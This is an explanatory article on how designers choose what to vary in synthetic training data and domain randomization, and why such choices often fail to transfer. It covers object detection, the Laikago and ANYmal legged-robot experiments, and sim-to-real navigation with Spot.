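# Why synthetic training data designed on human intuition often fails to make learned systems robust

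## Synthetic training data, and how designers decide what to vary

Synthetic training data are examples produced for a machine-learning system to learn from, in place of examples recorded from the world. They can come from a simulator, a renderer, a program, a generative model or a deliberate edit. Examples include a rendered picture of a kitchen with the position of every cup attached, a simulated minute of a robot walking, and a customer complaint that a language model wrote to order. In data augmentation, a related technique, a developer makes altered copies of training examples, such as mirrored photographs, while keeping their labels correct.

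Synthetic data is attractive mainly because it costs less than real data. To teach a network to locate an object on a table, somebody has to measure the object's position in thousands of real photographs, but a program that draws the scene already has the coordinates. Training on real robots also brings wear and danger. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that each real attempt takes time, equipment, energy and human supervision, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. Simulation can also supply situations that are rare or hard to reach. For *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 patches of artificial mountain-bike trail, totaling more than 46 km, and could place roots, drops and jumps wherever they wanted. With text, privacy often prevents the use of real data. Kapania,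 Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 AI practitioners and responsible-AI experts for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, and heard of synthetic legal documents and medical records that replaced real ones nobody could get permission to use.

### What the designer has to choose

A factor of variation is a property of the data that a designer can change separately from the rest, such as lighting, camera position, friction or wording. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that some factors have no influence (the mass of an idealized rolling ball) while others are crucial (the length of a pendulum that a controller must keep upright). They recommend identifying the essential parameters first. The equations show which parameters matter for a ball or a pendulum, but mostly not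 for a walking machine or a cluttered kitchen, so designers follow common practice there. According to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026), developers typically vary masses, geometries and scaling factors when simulating dynamics, and textures, lighting and field of view when simulating vision.

Designers must then choose a range for each factor, and a wide range can harm the performance of the policy, the learned function that turns a robot's or agent's observations into actions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot, and lose precision where the task needs fast, accurate motion. It proposes starting with system identification, in which engineers estimate a real machine's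 physical parameters from measurements. They then set the simulator to match and randomize only around the remaining uncertainty.

Designers pay less attention to how the factors combine. Most methods draw each parameter independently, which Muratore and colleagues note is simple but severely limits what the distribution can express. If size and mass are drawn independently, for example, some large crates will weigh as little as an envelope. *GOTT* (2026), a paper on robot hands, avoids this by computing each object's base mass from its density and randomized size, then multiplying that mass by a random factor between 0.5 and 3. Developers must also decide when to draw new values, and they usually do so once per episode (one simulated attempt). If they resized a stack of cubes at every time step, the cubes would intersect or lose contact, and the stack would move for no physical reason.

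Designers also decide on fidelity, which is how closely a simulator reproduces real physics or real images. Muratore and colleagues report that random colour patterns found on no real object have made object detectors more robust, but they found no research suggesting that physically impossible dynamics, such as bodies with negative mass, help. Researchers still disagree about how much visual realism is worth the effort.

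### Domain randomization

Domain randomization combines these choices by training a system on simulated scenes whose parameters the developer draws at random from chosen ranges. Tobin, Fong and colleagues gave the technique its present form in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), but the idea is older. In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to sensors and actuators during learning, which Muratore and colleagues call arguably the first transfer from simulation to reality in robotics. Recent methods differ mainly by changing the simulator's own parameters.

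Let ξ stand for the full list of simulator settings (colours, lights, masses, delays), p(ξ) for the distribution the designer has chosen over them, and θ for the adjustable weights of the network. Write ℓ(θ, ξ) for the average loss, or error, that a network with weights θ incurs in the simulated world with settings ξ. Domain randomization looks for the θ that minimizes

L(θ) = E[ ℓ(θ, ξ) ], with ξ ~ p(ξ).

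In practice, the program draws a ξ, renders a scene or runs an episode, computes the loss, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards, uses the same formula but maximizes expected reward instead of minimizing loss.

This objective does not include the real world. Designers hope that some setting ξ* reproduces the real world well enough, and that p(ξ) gives weight to the region around ξ*. Then, as Tobin and colleagues put it, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". Such a ξ* may not exist, because a simulator is still an approximation even when its parameters are measured perfectly. And because L is an average, a network can do well on it while doing badly near ξ*. Experiments with measured ranges have since shown that covering real conditions in training is not enough to ensure good performance in the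 real world.

Tobin and colleagues tested the idea on a simple task, in which a network had to output the coordinates of an object on a table from one webcam image. They trained it only on crude renderings. Every surface had a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern, and up to ten irrelevant objects ("distractors") shared the table. The lights varied in number, position and character, and the camera moved within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm. On 480 real images of eight geometric objects, the detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot that relied on two of them picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts. This is zero-shot transfer, meaning use in the real world with no further training on real data. On simulated images the error was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm. The difference is the sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance when a system trained in simulation is used in the real world.

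They also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one ingredient at a time to measure its effect. The table gives the average error on real images, in centimetres, with the spread they report.

| Training data | Object alone | With distractors | With occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 1.7 | 2.4 ± 3.0 |
| No added image noise | 1.4 ± 0.7 | 1.9 ± 2.0 | 2.4 ± 2.8 |
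| No camera randomization | 2.0 ± 2.1 | 2.4 ± 2.3 | 2.9 ± 3.5 |
| No distractors | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 7.2 ± 4.5 | 7.4 ± 5.3 |

Including distractors in training made a very large difference when the real table was cluttered and almost none when it was bare. Randomizing the camera helped slightly, and adding image noise had almost no effect. In a separate test, accuracy fell markedly with fewer than 1,000 distinct sets of textures, but that test also limited the number of lighting conditions, so the drop could have come from either or both. Still, most of what these designers chose to vary was useful.

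### Robustness, and what a held-out score leaves out

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Robustness is how well performance holds up under a specified shift. Calling a system robust is not very informative unless the shift is named, because a detector can handle clutter and still fail when the camera moves slightly.

Designers usually test a trained model on examples set aside before training. With synthetic data, those examples come from the same generator as the training data, with the same p(ξ) and the same omissions, so the score measures performance without any distribution shift. Tobin and colleagues used a held-out simulated set, but their model's error was still about three to five times larger on real images than on simulated ones.

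A good held-out score often comes from a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which the training images always showed stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images that followed this pattern, but dropped to guessing on images that didn't. It had learned to use location, whereas a person would have used shape. Both rules fit the training images equally well, so no test on similar images could have shown which one the network had learned. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that recognised hospital-specific marks on X-ray scans, such as a metal token, and based its predictions partly on each hospital's rate of pneumonia. The designer of a synthetic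 dataset can introduce a similar shortcut without noticing, for instance by rendering every damaged part against the same background.

Sometimes a shortcut improves the training score, so the best-scoring predictor has to use it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. They focus on a subtler problem they call underspecification, where many predictors score equally well on held-out data and training returns an arbitrary one of them. In vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they found that a change as trivial as a new random seed could alter a model's behaviour on tests built around a particular shift without changing its held-out score. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reaches a similar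 conclusion about choosing models by their in-domain score, and adds that a high score on shifted data can itself be an accident.

### A worked example with three inputs

Suppose a label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a classifier receives three numbers.

- Input 1 is y plus noise of variance 1. It is an honest signal, though a noisy one.
- Input 2 has nothing to do with y. It is what the designer varies; call it brightness.
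- Input 3 is y plus noise of variance 0.25 in the synthetic data. In reality an independent coin flip, +1 or −1, takes the place of y, with the same noise on top.

Because all the noise is normally distributed and independent, the best linear classifier weights each input by its average value when y = +1, divided by its variance. The weights are 1/1 = 1 for input 1, zero for input 2 and 1/0.25 = 4 for input 3. The classifier computes S = x₁ + 4x₃ and outputs +1 when S is positive.

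When y = +1, S has mean 1 + 4 = 5 and variance 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5 on synthetic data. The classifier is therefore right with probability Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.236), or 98.7%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By symmetry, the probability is the same when y = −1.

In reality the coin agrees with the label half the time, and accuracy in those cases is again 98.7%. In the other half, S has mean 1 − 4 = −3 and the same variance, so accuracy is Φ(−3/√5) = Φ(−1.342), or 9.0%. The average accuracy is 53.9%, barely better than guessing.

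Now the designer, worried about brightness, makes input 2 vary ten times as widely. Input 2 carries no information about the label at any range, so its weight stays at zero and accuracy doesn't change on synthetic or real data. If the designer instead randomizes input 3 with a coin flip in the synthetic data, as in the real data, that input loses its weight and the classifier relies on input 1 alone. Accuracy is then Φ(1) = 84.1% on both synthetic and real data.

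On held-out synthetic data, the useless change looks harmless and the useful one lowers the score by more than 14 points, so a designer who selects by that score will reject the useful one. Input 3 can still be worth relying on. If it agreed with the label in a fraction q of real cases, the original classifier would score about 9.0 + 89.7q per cent, which beats 84.1% once q exceeds roughly 0.84. Whether to randomize a cue therefore depends on how often the cue holds in use, which a designer can't learn from the generator.

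The example assumes unlimited data and a linear rule, which slightly favors the argument against varying brightness. A deep network can fail on brightness values absent from its training data even if brightness is irrelevant to the label, and this is the legitimate reason to vary it.

### How designers' beliefs come to light

We can't say that designers' intuition failed without knowing what they believed, and they seldom write it down beforehand. Most of the evidence is indirect, and the most common kind is the published ranges over which they vary simulation parameters. *GOTT* varies object friction from 0.5 to 1.5. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) lists static friction from 0.3 to 1.6 for a walking humanoid. For a small drone, *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026) recommends scaling mass by 0.8 to 1.2 and drag by 0.7 to 1.3. These ranges are for different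 machines, so they don't contradict one another. But Muratore and colleagues observe that the details of randomization are crucial and rarely discussed.

Some developers do give reasons for what they vary. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) argues that because model parameters are uncertain, sampling them near their nominal values should make the policy less sensitive to them. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* advises developers to randomize coefficients such as mass and thrust instead of forces, on the theory that the policy will otherwise memorize disturbances, which is a testable claim about what happens during training.

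All this is weaker evidence of what designers believe than it seems. A designer may have chosen a published range out of conviction, carried it over from an earlier project, or settled on it after others failed. The drone developers, for example, used ranges they found to work well in practice. Some designers may have no definite belief. The practitioners Kapania and colleagues interviewed, most of whom worked with text, struggled to define what makes synthetic data good and mostly checked it by "eyeballing".

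Researchers rarely record their predictions, but Tobin and colleagues did. They expected transfer to require starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With enough simulated images, though, networks with random starting weights did nearly as well, and the best detector for a given object was often one trained without any photographs. Although the prediction was about a training method rather than which factors to vary, it took an ablation to show that it was wrong.

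## Walking robots: randomizing mass, motor strength and delay

In 2020 two teams published walking policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, and disagreed about whether those policies needed domain randomization. The randomization applied to the robot's dynamics, including its masses, motor strength, and latency, which is the delay between a sensor reading and the motors' response. *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (Peng, Coumans and colleagues, 2020) found that policies trained without randomization failed on the real robot for most of the movements tested. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) reported that the robot could walk using policies trained without it.

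### Two policies for one robot

Peng and colleagues fitted motion recordings of a real dog to the robot's proportions and trained a policy in simulation to reproduce them. Thirty times a second, the policy received the body's orientation and joint angles at three recent time steps, its own last three actions, and the poses it should reach over the next second or so. It then returned a target angle for each joint. At the start of every episode, the simulator drew mass and motor strength each between 0.8 and 1.2 times the default, inertia (resistance to rotation) between 0.5 and 1.5 times the default, and latency between 0 and 40 ms. It also varied the friction in the motors and under the feet.

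The team didn't expect randomization alone to be enough, because the simulator leaves out some real effects. So they compressed the drawn values into a short numerical code and gave it to the policy as an extra input. On the real robot, they searched for the code that made the policy work best, using about 50 trials of 5 to 10 seconds per policy. Randomization without this search was enough for stepping in place and sideways. During livelier movements, such as a spin or a dog's pace (both legs on one side swing together), the robot was prone to falling without the search.

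Xie and colleagues also trained their policy to follow a reference motion, but theirs was crude, with the feet rising and falling in sine waves while the body moves at constant speed. They used 240 million samples of simulated experience, close to the 200 million that Peng and colleagues used. Their policy also received the body's velocity, which the real robot can't measure directly, so a filter estimated it from the accelerometer, the joint sensors and the feet. Their motors held the target angles less stiffly, with a gain of 40 compared with 220 for Peng and colleagues.

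Before running the policies on the real robot, Xie and colleagues measured in simulation how much disturbance each could take. They added mass to the robot's body, weakened the motors, delayed the signals, pushed the robot sideways for five seconds, and sent it up and down slopes. A policy passed if the robot kept its balance for more than ten seconds, even if it ignored the commanded speed. Although the policies had met none of these disturbances in training, they tolerated far more than they were likely to meet on the real robot. The trotting policies tolerated an average of 9 kg of extra mass and the pacing policies 20 kg, while the manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically accurate to within 5 per cent. Both tolerated 17 ms of latency, and Xie and colleagues put the real robot's latency at under 4 ms.

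Both gaits then worked on the real Laikago with no adaptation. The team repeated most of the tests on the robot, using a box of bricks as the extra mass, but tested only one policy per gait to avoid damaging it. The trotting policy carried 10 kg and tolerated 16 ms of latency, close to its results in simulation. The pacing policy carried only 8 kg. Neither gait managed an uphill slope steeper than 4 degrees, compared with 11 and 13 degrees in simulation. The simulator was therefore wrong in places, but the policies had enough margin to work despite its errors.

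### The design choices that broke transfer

Xie and colleagues made their design more like that of Peng and colleagues to explain why the earlier work had got a different result. They removed body velocity from the pacing policy's inputs and raised the trotting policy's motor gain to 160. They did not go as high as 220 because that could make the robot unstable. They trained each altered policy with and without randomization. For the randomized versions, they varied mass by ±20 per cent, inertia by ±50 per cent, motor gain by ±20 units and latency from 0 to 20 ms. The table shows the largest disturbance the policies withstood in simulation, averaged over three policies per row, and the outcome on the robot.

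| Policy | Added mass (kg) | Latency (ms) | Sideways push (N) | Uphill slope (degrees) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 43 ± 2 | 13 ± 1 | success |
| Pace, no velocity input | 18 ± 0 | 12 ± 2 | 22 ± 0 | 4 ± 0 | failure |
| Pace, no velocity input, randomized | 9 ± 4 | 38 ± 2 | 13 ± 5 | 4 ± 1 | failure |
| Trot, original design | 9 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 50 ± 7 | 11 ± 1 | success |
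| Trot, gain 160 | 18 ± 12 | 17 ± 4 | 18 ± 6 | 10 ± 0 | failure |
| Trot, gain 160, randomized | 8 ± 1 | 41 ± 1 | 12 ± 8 | 12 ± 1 | failure |

All the altered policies failed on the robot, whether or not the team had randomized the dynamics. Without a velocity input, the pacing robot couldn't control its sideways drift and often fell sideways. The team tried the seemingly obvious remedy of adding sideways pushes to the training, but the robot fell in the same way. The policy needed a velocity measurement, and varying the simulated masses or pushes did not supply it.

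This shows that either change is enough to break transfer in Xie and colleagues' system. It is weaker evidence about why Peng and colleagues' policies failed, because Xie and colleagues tested each change on only one gait and didn't retrain the earlier system, which used a different simulator and livelier reference motions. Peng and colleagues' robot could also step in place with randomization alone, despite its stiff motors and lack of a velocity input.

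### Why soft motors narrow the gap

The policy doesn't set the motors' force directly. It sends each joint a target angle, and a simple controller converts this into a torque (turning force):

torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed.

The gain k_p sets how hard the motor pulls towards the target, and k_d damps the motion. Suppose a joint is momentarily still and must produce 20 newton-metres of torque. The policy must set the target 0.5 radians beyond the joint's current position if k_p = 40, but only 0.125 radians beyond it if k_p = 160. Suppose the foot then touches the ground slightly earlier than in simulation, leaving the joint 0.1 radians from its simulated position. The torque is off by 4 newton-metres with k_p = 40 and by 16 with k_p = 160.

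With a soft gain, the target angle mainly serves to set the force, and the leg never gets near that angle. With a stiff gain, the leg goes almost exactly where the policy sends it, and the forces depend on whether the ground is exactly where it was in simulation. Xie and colleagues found that a hip joint's angle was far from its target at a gain of 40 and close to it at 160. On the stiff robot, a foot sometimes kicked backwards because the policy controlled it as if it were bearing weight when it hadn't yet landed.

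They took the idea from *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which used a gain of 50 on ANYmal, a larger quadruped. Hwangbo and colleagues explain that such a policy learns to expect position errors and uses them to produce force. Raising their gain to 80 made no noticeable difference, so the exact value doesn't seem to matter much within the soft range.

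*Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) points out that soft gains also make the simulator easier to get right. A joint under this kind of control behaves roughly like a weight on a spring. If we ignore damping, its natural frequency is proportional to √k_p, so quadrupling the gain doubles the frequency. The simulator must then reproduce faster motion, and engineers often can't shake a real robot fast enough to measure how it responds. ANYmal's structure limited the paper's tests to 2 Hz.

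### What randomization bought, and what it cost

In the altered designs, randomization increased tolerance of latency from 12 to 38 ms for the pace and from 17 to 41 ms for the trot. The added tolerance was of no use on a robot with less than 4 ms of latency. The pacing policies' resistance to sideways pushes dropped from 22 to 13 newtons, and they could carry half as much extra mass. The trotting policies also resisted pushes less well, but that difference could be chance, given three policies per row and spreads of 6 and 8 newtons.

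Randomization didn't even reliably help with the quantities the team had randomized. Without it, the pacing policies that had no velocity input stayed upright until the motor gain fell to about 24, but after training with gains as low as 20, they needed a gain of about 30 to stay upright.

Those numbers come from policies that failed on the robot anyway, but randomization also slowed a policy that worked. When Xie and colleagues added it to the original trotting design, top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot. A fast stride may depend on timing that works at 4 ms of latency but trips the robot at 20 ms. If training includes both delays, a slower stride that works at both can do better on average. The real robot then walks slowly because its policy was trained to handle a delay it doesn't have.

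Xie and colleagues also found a case where randomization worked as intended. When they randomized only latency, from 0 to 20 ms, the latency the policy could tolerate rose from 17 to 32 ms, both in simulation and on the robot, where they added the delay artificially. The Laikago didn't need the extra tolerance, though a robot with slower electronics would have. They concluded that developers should first find out in simulation which errors make a policy fail, and then randomize or model only those.

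### Minitaur and the origin of the 40 ms range

Peng and colleagues' latency range probably came from a robot like that. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had trained policies for the Minitaur, a quadruped with eight motors, in *Sim-to-Real*. Five of the six ranges in the Laikago paper match theirs exactly, and three researchers worked on both papers.

Tan and colleagues based the Minitaur's ranges on measurements. They took the robot apart to weigh its pieces, and timed the latency by sending a motor a brief pulse and waiting for the sensors to report the movement. The latency was typically 15 to 19 ms but could fluctuate because the onboard computer didn't run a real-time operating system. A range of 0 to 40 ms leaves a sensible margin around that. For the Laikago, 40 ms is ten times the latency that Xie and colleagues estimated, although Peng and colleagues' set-up may have been slower.

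Tan and colleagues also tested which training conditions produced controllers that worked on the Minitaur. For each condition, they trained 100 controllers and ran the three that scored best in simulation on the robot three times each. Controllers from the basic simulator did well in simulation and badly on the robot, and adding random pushes during training didn't fix this. Controllers from an improved simulator, with a realistic motor model and the measured latency, performed about as well on the robot as in simulation. Without either the motor model or the latency, the controllers didn't work on the robot.

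Xie and colleagues cite the Minitaur as a robot that needed randomized latency, but the experiment shows only that the simulator had to include a realistic delay. Tan and colleagues found that randomization narrowed the gap further, but they reported the combined effect of all the randomized parameters and the random pushes, so their results don't show how much varying the latency contributed. Their randomized controllers performed more evenly across simulated conditions but worse on average, a drawback that Xie and colleagues also found later.

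The Minitaur trotted better in reality when its policy received only four numbers (the tilt of the body in two directions and how fast each was changing) than when it also received the eight motor angles, even though the larger set had scored higher in simulation. Tan and colleagues think that with more inputs, the real robot was less likely to meet combinations resembling those in training. The Laikago, by contrast, fell over when its policy lost an input. Designers therefore can't assume that policies generally transfer better with fewer inputs, or with more.

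### Learned motor models

The first model of the Minitaur's motors assumed that torque rises in proportion to current, as it does in an ideal motor. A real motor's torque levels off at high current, so the real Minitaur often sank to the floor or failed to lift its feet under controllers that worked in simulation. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) reproduces this failure entirely in simulation. A policy trained for robustness on the idealized motor tended to sink to the ground when the researchers switched to the realistic one. Randomizing motor strength is a poor substitute for the right curve, because it multiplies torque by the same factor at every current, whereas a real motor falls short of the ideal mainly at high current.

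ANYmal's motors were harder to model because each drives its joint through gears and a spring, with several layers of control software in between. Hwangbo and colleagues spent more than a week tuning a conventional model of this chain without much success. They then trained a small neural network, called an actuator network, to predict a joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. To collect the data, they moved the robot's feet in sine waves of varying size and frequency and disturbed the robot by hand. This took less than four minutes because twelve identical motors each supplied 400 readings per second. On movements from the finished walking policies, the network's predictions were off by 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model that assumed an ideal motor.

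They put this network inside the simulator and trained the walking policy against it. The real robot followed commands more accurately than it had with the best existing controller, and a separate policy broke ANYmal's speed record by 25 per cent. They also trained policies the same way with an ideal motor model and with the hand-tuned model. Neither policy could take a step without falling, and the legs shook violently, probably because the simulated delays were wrong. The training randomized link masses by up to 15 per cent and centres of mass by up to 2 cm, but in this case randomizing the body did not make up for an inaccurate motor model.

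### Quadrupeds and humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports the 2020 finding most clearly for motors. Bjelonic and colleagues trained three policies for ANYmal with identical rewards and no randomization of the robot's dynamics. They trained one without a motor model, one with a newer version of the actuator network, and one with motor parameters fitted to the real robot. When the team commanded the robot to walk forward at 1 m/s, the policy trained without a motor model lost control within about three seconds, and a safety crane caught the robot. With either of the other policies, the robot walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s.

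The fitted model is much simpler than a neural network. The team hung the robot in the air, swung its legs for about 20 seconds, and searched for the simulator settings that best reproduced the recorded joint angles. The 49 settings were the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each of twelve joints, plus one delay for the whole robot, which came out at 7.5 ms. On another of their quadrupeds, Tytan, the fitted inertia of a hip joint was about four times what they expected from the motor alone. If a designer had randomized that inertia by ±50 per cent around the expected value, the range would not have included the fitted value. The team has since used the method on at least ten more machines, including humanoids and robot hands.

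This experiment leaves part of the 2020 question open. Bjelonic and colleagues stopped randomizing the robot itself but still randomized ground friction, pushes and terrain. Xie and colleagues had made a similar distinction between the robot and its surroundings. Bjelonic's team also didn't train a policy on ANYmal with heavy randomization and no motor model for comparison, though they argue that the ranges needed would grow rapidly with stepping frequency. They report that ANYmal used 32 per cent less energy per unit of weight and distance than in earlier tests. They attribute this to accurate fitting, which removed the need for randomization and let the robot walk with straighter knees. But the earlier tests used an older model of the robot, so randomization may account for only part of the difference.

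Other recent papers contain less controlled evidence. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports significant trouble with transfer on a quadruped with a motor gain of only 20, before its developers added an actuator network. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) describes torque efficiency as especially useful to randomize when a two-legged robot has to climb a half-metre step, because the knee motor can reach its torque limit there. The robot's developers varied the delay in torque commands by no more than 3 ms. Motor strength, which is commonly randomized, can therefore matter a great deal when the task pushes a motor to its limit.

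Some developers reproduce the behavior of the robot's sensors in simulation instead of adding variation. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) describes a humanoid whose accelerometers have a limited range. The developers cut off the simulated readings at the same limits. They also estimated simulated joint speed from successive positions, as the real robot does, although the simulator could have supplied the exact value. They still randomized latency, but only from 0 to 10 ms.

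Long lists of randomized quantities are still in use. For a legged robot that explores mazes, *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) varied the trunk's mass and centre of mass, the size of the feet, the collision geometry, gravity, three joint properties, motor strength and delays, among other things. *HuMBLE* (2026) is closer to what Xie and colleagues recommended. It randomized joint friction for the humanoid robot Atlas because Atlas's ankle mechanism tended to stick. It added rough ground to the training after stiff ankles made a robot stumble on landings that had caused no trouble in simulation. Each policy still starts on flat ground, so that it can learn the style of the human movements before the randomization interferes.

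## Indoor navigation: when a cruder simulator transfers better

In *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022), Truong, Rudolph and colleagues found that legged robots navigated buildings better when their policies were trained with almost no physics, both in simulation and on a real robot. They were testing the belief that more accurate physics always means better transfer, which they called "natural and almost self-evident". That belief fits the earlier results on ANYmal and the Minitaur, where walking policies transferred only after engineers had modelled the motors accurately.

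### Full physics and simple motion

In this task, a robot starts in an unfamiliar building, without a map, and must reach a point specified only relative to its starting position. It has a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view, and a running estimate of its own position. Once a second, the policy chooses forward, sideways and turning speeds. A separate low-level controller moves the legs to produce that motion.

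Truong and colleagues trained policies for three quadrupeds, Unitree's A1 and AlienGo and Boston Dynamics' Spot. They used the Habitat and iGibson simulators and 3D scans of real interiors. Under full physics, the low-level controller sent torques to the joints 240 times per simulated second, and the simulator computed the contact forces and the body's movement. The simple version moved the robot directly to where one second at the commanded velocity would take it, without simulating its steps. If the robot would have hit something, it stayed where it was.

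They then tested the policies in both simulators under both kinds of motion, on 1,100 episodes in 110 scanned spaces kept out of training. When the A1 had to walk under full physics in iGibson, policies trained there on simple motion succeeded 62.1 per cent of the time. Policies trained there on full physics succeeded only 24.2 per cent of the time, even though they were tested on the kind of motion they had trained on.

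The full-physics policies also performed much worse when tested in a different simulator. For the A1, policies trained in Habitat succeeded in 49.8 per cent of episodes in Habitat but only 22.3 per cent in iGibson. Both simulators use the Bullet physics engine, so they should differ less from each other than from the real world.

The comparison was slightly unfair to full physics, because the low-level controller changed between training and testing. The controller used in the main tests follows commands better but is too slow for training, so the full-physics policies had trained with a simpler one. When the team repeated the iGibson tests with the simpler controller, simple motion still did better in every case except the A1 trained on simple motion in iGibson, which is the case behind the 62.1 per cent figure. So part of that 38-point gap probably came from the change of controller.

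### Fifteen runs in a lobby

For the real-world test, the team sent Spot along five routes, averaging 10 metres, through a furnished office lobby. They ran three policies of each type on each route, for 15 runs per type, and repeated the routes in a scanned copy of the lobby. Path efficiency in the table is the length of the shortest route divided by the distance travelled, with failed runs counted as zero. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle. Spot's safety system was set to intervene at 10 cm.

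| Training | Success, simulated lobby (%) | Success, real lobby (%) | Path efficiency, real (%) | Actions per run | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full physics, Habitat | 60 | 40 | 28.2 | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Full physics, iGibson | 20 | 67 | 46.6 | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Simple motion, Habitat | 93 | 100 | 82.7 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Simple motion, noise measured one direction at a time | 80 | 100 | 87.8 | 27.1 | 2.5 |
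| Simple motion, noise measured in all directions at once | 80 | 100 | 88.8 | 22.7 | 2.8 |

The paper's opening figure gives 20 to 60 per cent for the full-physics policies, which matches their scores in the simulated lobby, not on the robot.

The test was small, with one robot in one lobby, and a success rate of 67 per cent means 10 runs out of 15. If the runs were independent, two equally good policies would show a gap as wide as 15 successes to 10 about 4 per cent of the time by chance. But the runs weren't fully independent, because they shared five routes and three policies. The gap between 15 and 6 is much harder to explain by chance, and the near-collisions differ in the same direction.

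### Overfitting or too little experience

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the policy overfits, learning habits that suit only its own simulator's errors. The other is that full physics is slow to compute, so the policy gets less practice.

The main evidence for overfitting is the drop in performance between simulators, which the team also tracked during training. For the A1, the gap between Habitat and iGibson grew from 7.8 points after 12 million steps to 27.2 points after 50 million. It grew much less for the other two robots, from 5.7 to 8.1 points for the AlienGo and from 14.0 to 15.6 for Spot, whose gap had peaked at 21.6 in between. A growing gap is limited evidence of overfitting, because a policy that rarely succeeds in either simulator has little to lose by switching, so the gap can widen simply because the policy improves. The real Spot's behaviour is stronger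 evidence. The full-physics policies commanded low speeds and often got stuck around obstacles. Fast walking could be unstable in the simulator but not on the robot, so the policies had learned to walk more slowly than Spot needed to.

When both sets of A1 policies were tested under full physics in Habitat, those trained under full physics finished 12 points behind those trained with simple motion. Lack of experience can explain the gap. The simple-motion policies took 500 million training steps in three days, or about 1,900 a second. The full-physics policies took 50 million in seven days, or about 83 a second, which is 23 times slower. Overfitting can't explain the gap, because habits fitted to the full-physics simulator's errors should have helped in that simulator.

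That comparison changes the physics and the amount of practice together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A third cause may be the controller used for training, which followed commands rather poorly on robots other than the A1. A policy learns slowly if the robot doesn't go where it is sent.

### Adding measured noise to simple motion

Simple motion assumes that the robot does exactly what the policy asks, and no robot does. To correct this, Truong and colleagues gave the real Spot random velocity commands in an empty room and recorded the difference between the commanded and actual velocity. They collected 6,000 samples while commanding one direction at a time, and another 6,000 while commanding all three at once. They then fitted a normal distribution to the error in each direction. During training, the simulator moved the robot by

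distance = (commanded velocity + ε) × 1 second, with ε ~ N(μ, σ²),

drawing a new ε for each direction at every step. With all directions commanded at once, σ was 0.054 m/s forwards, 0.065 m/s sideways and 2.6 degrees per second in turning, and the average errors μ were close to zero.

This is domain randomization with a measured range, applied to the only part of the robot's motion that the policy can influence. It leaves out motor strength, foot friction and latency because the recorded error already includes their combined effect. The policies already succeeded in every run without noise, so their success rate couldn't rise. With noise, path efficiency rose from about 83 to 88 or 89 per cent, and near-collisions fell from 3.1 per run to 2.5 or 2.8. With 15 runs per row, these differences are suggestive at most. But the policies trained with noise scored lower in the simulated lobby than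 the Habitat policies trained without it, so a designer who relied on the simulated score would have rejected the noise.

Errors drawn independently from a normal distribution are unrelated to one another, but a real robot takes time to speed up and slow down, so each error is related to the last. *EIDA* (2026) goes further by learning how the target robot responds to commands and using that learned response to train the navigation policy. It reports benefits on a physical Go2, another Unitree quadruped.

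### Simple simulators also have errors to exploit

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, warns that policies can do very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies, and may then be dangerous on a real robot. Leaving out contact physics doesn't remove this risk. The best-documented case of such exploitation in navigation comes from the Habitat simulator with simple motion.

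*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a simulation built from a scan of the room. Nearly all of them succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between the two sets of success rates was only 0.18. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, while the real robot stopped when it touched something. The simulator also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so a policy could take a shortcut that seemed to pass through the corner of a wall.

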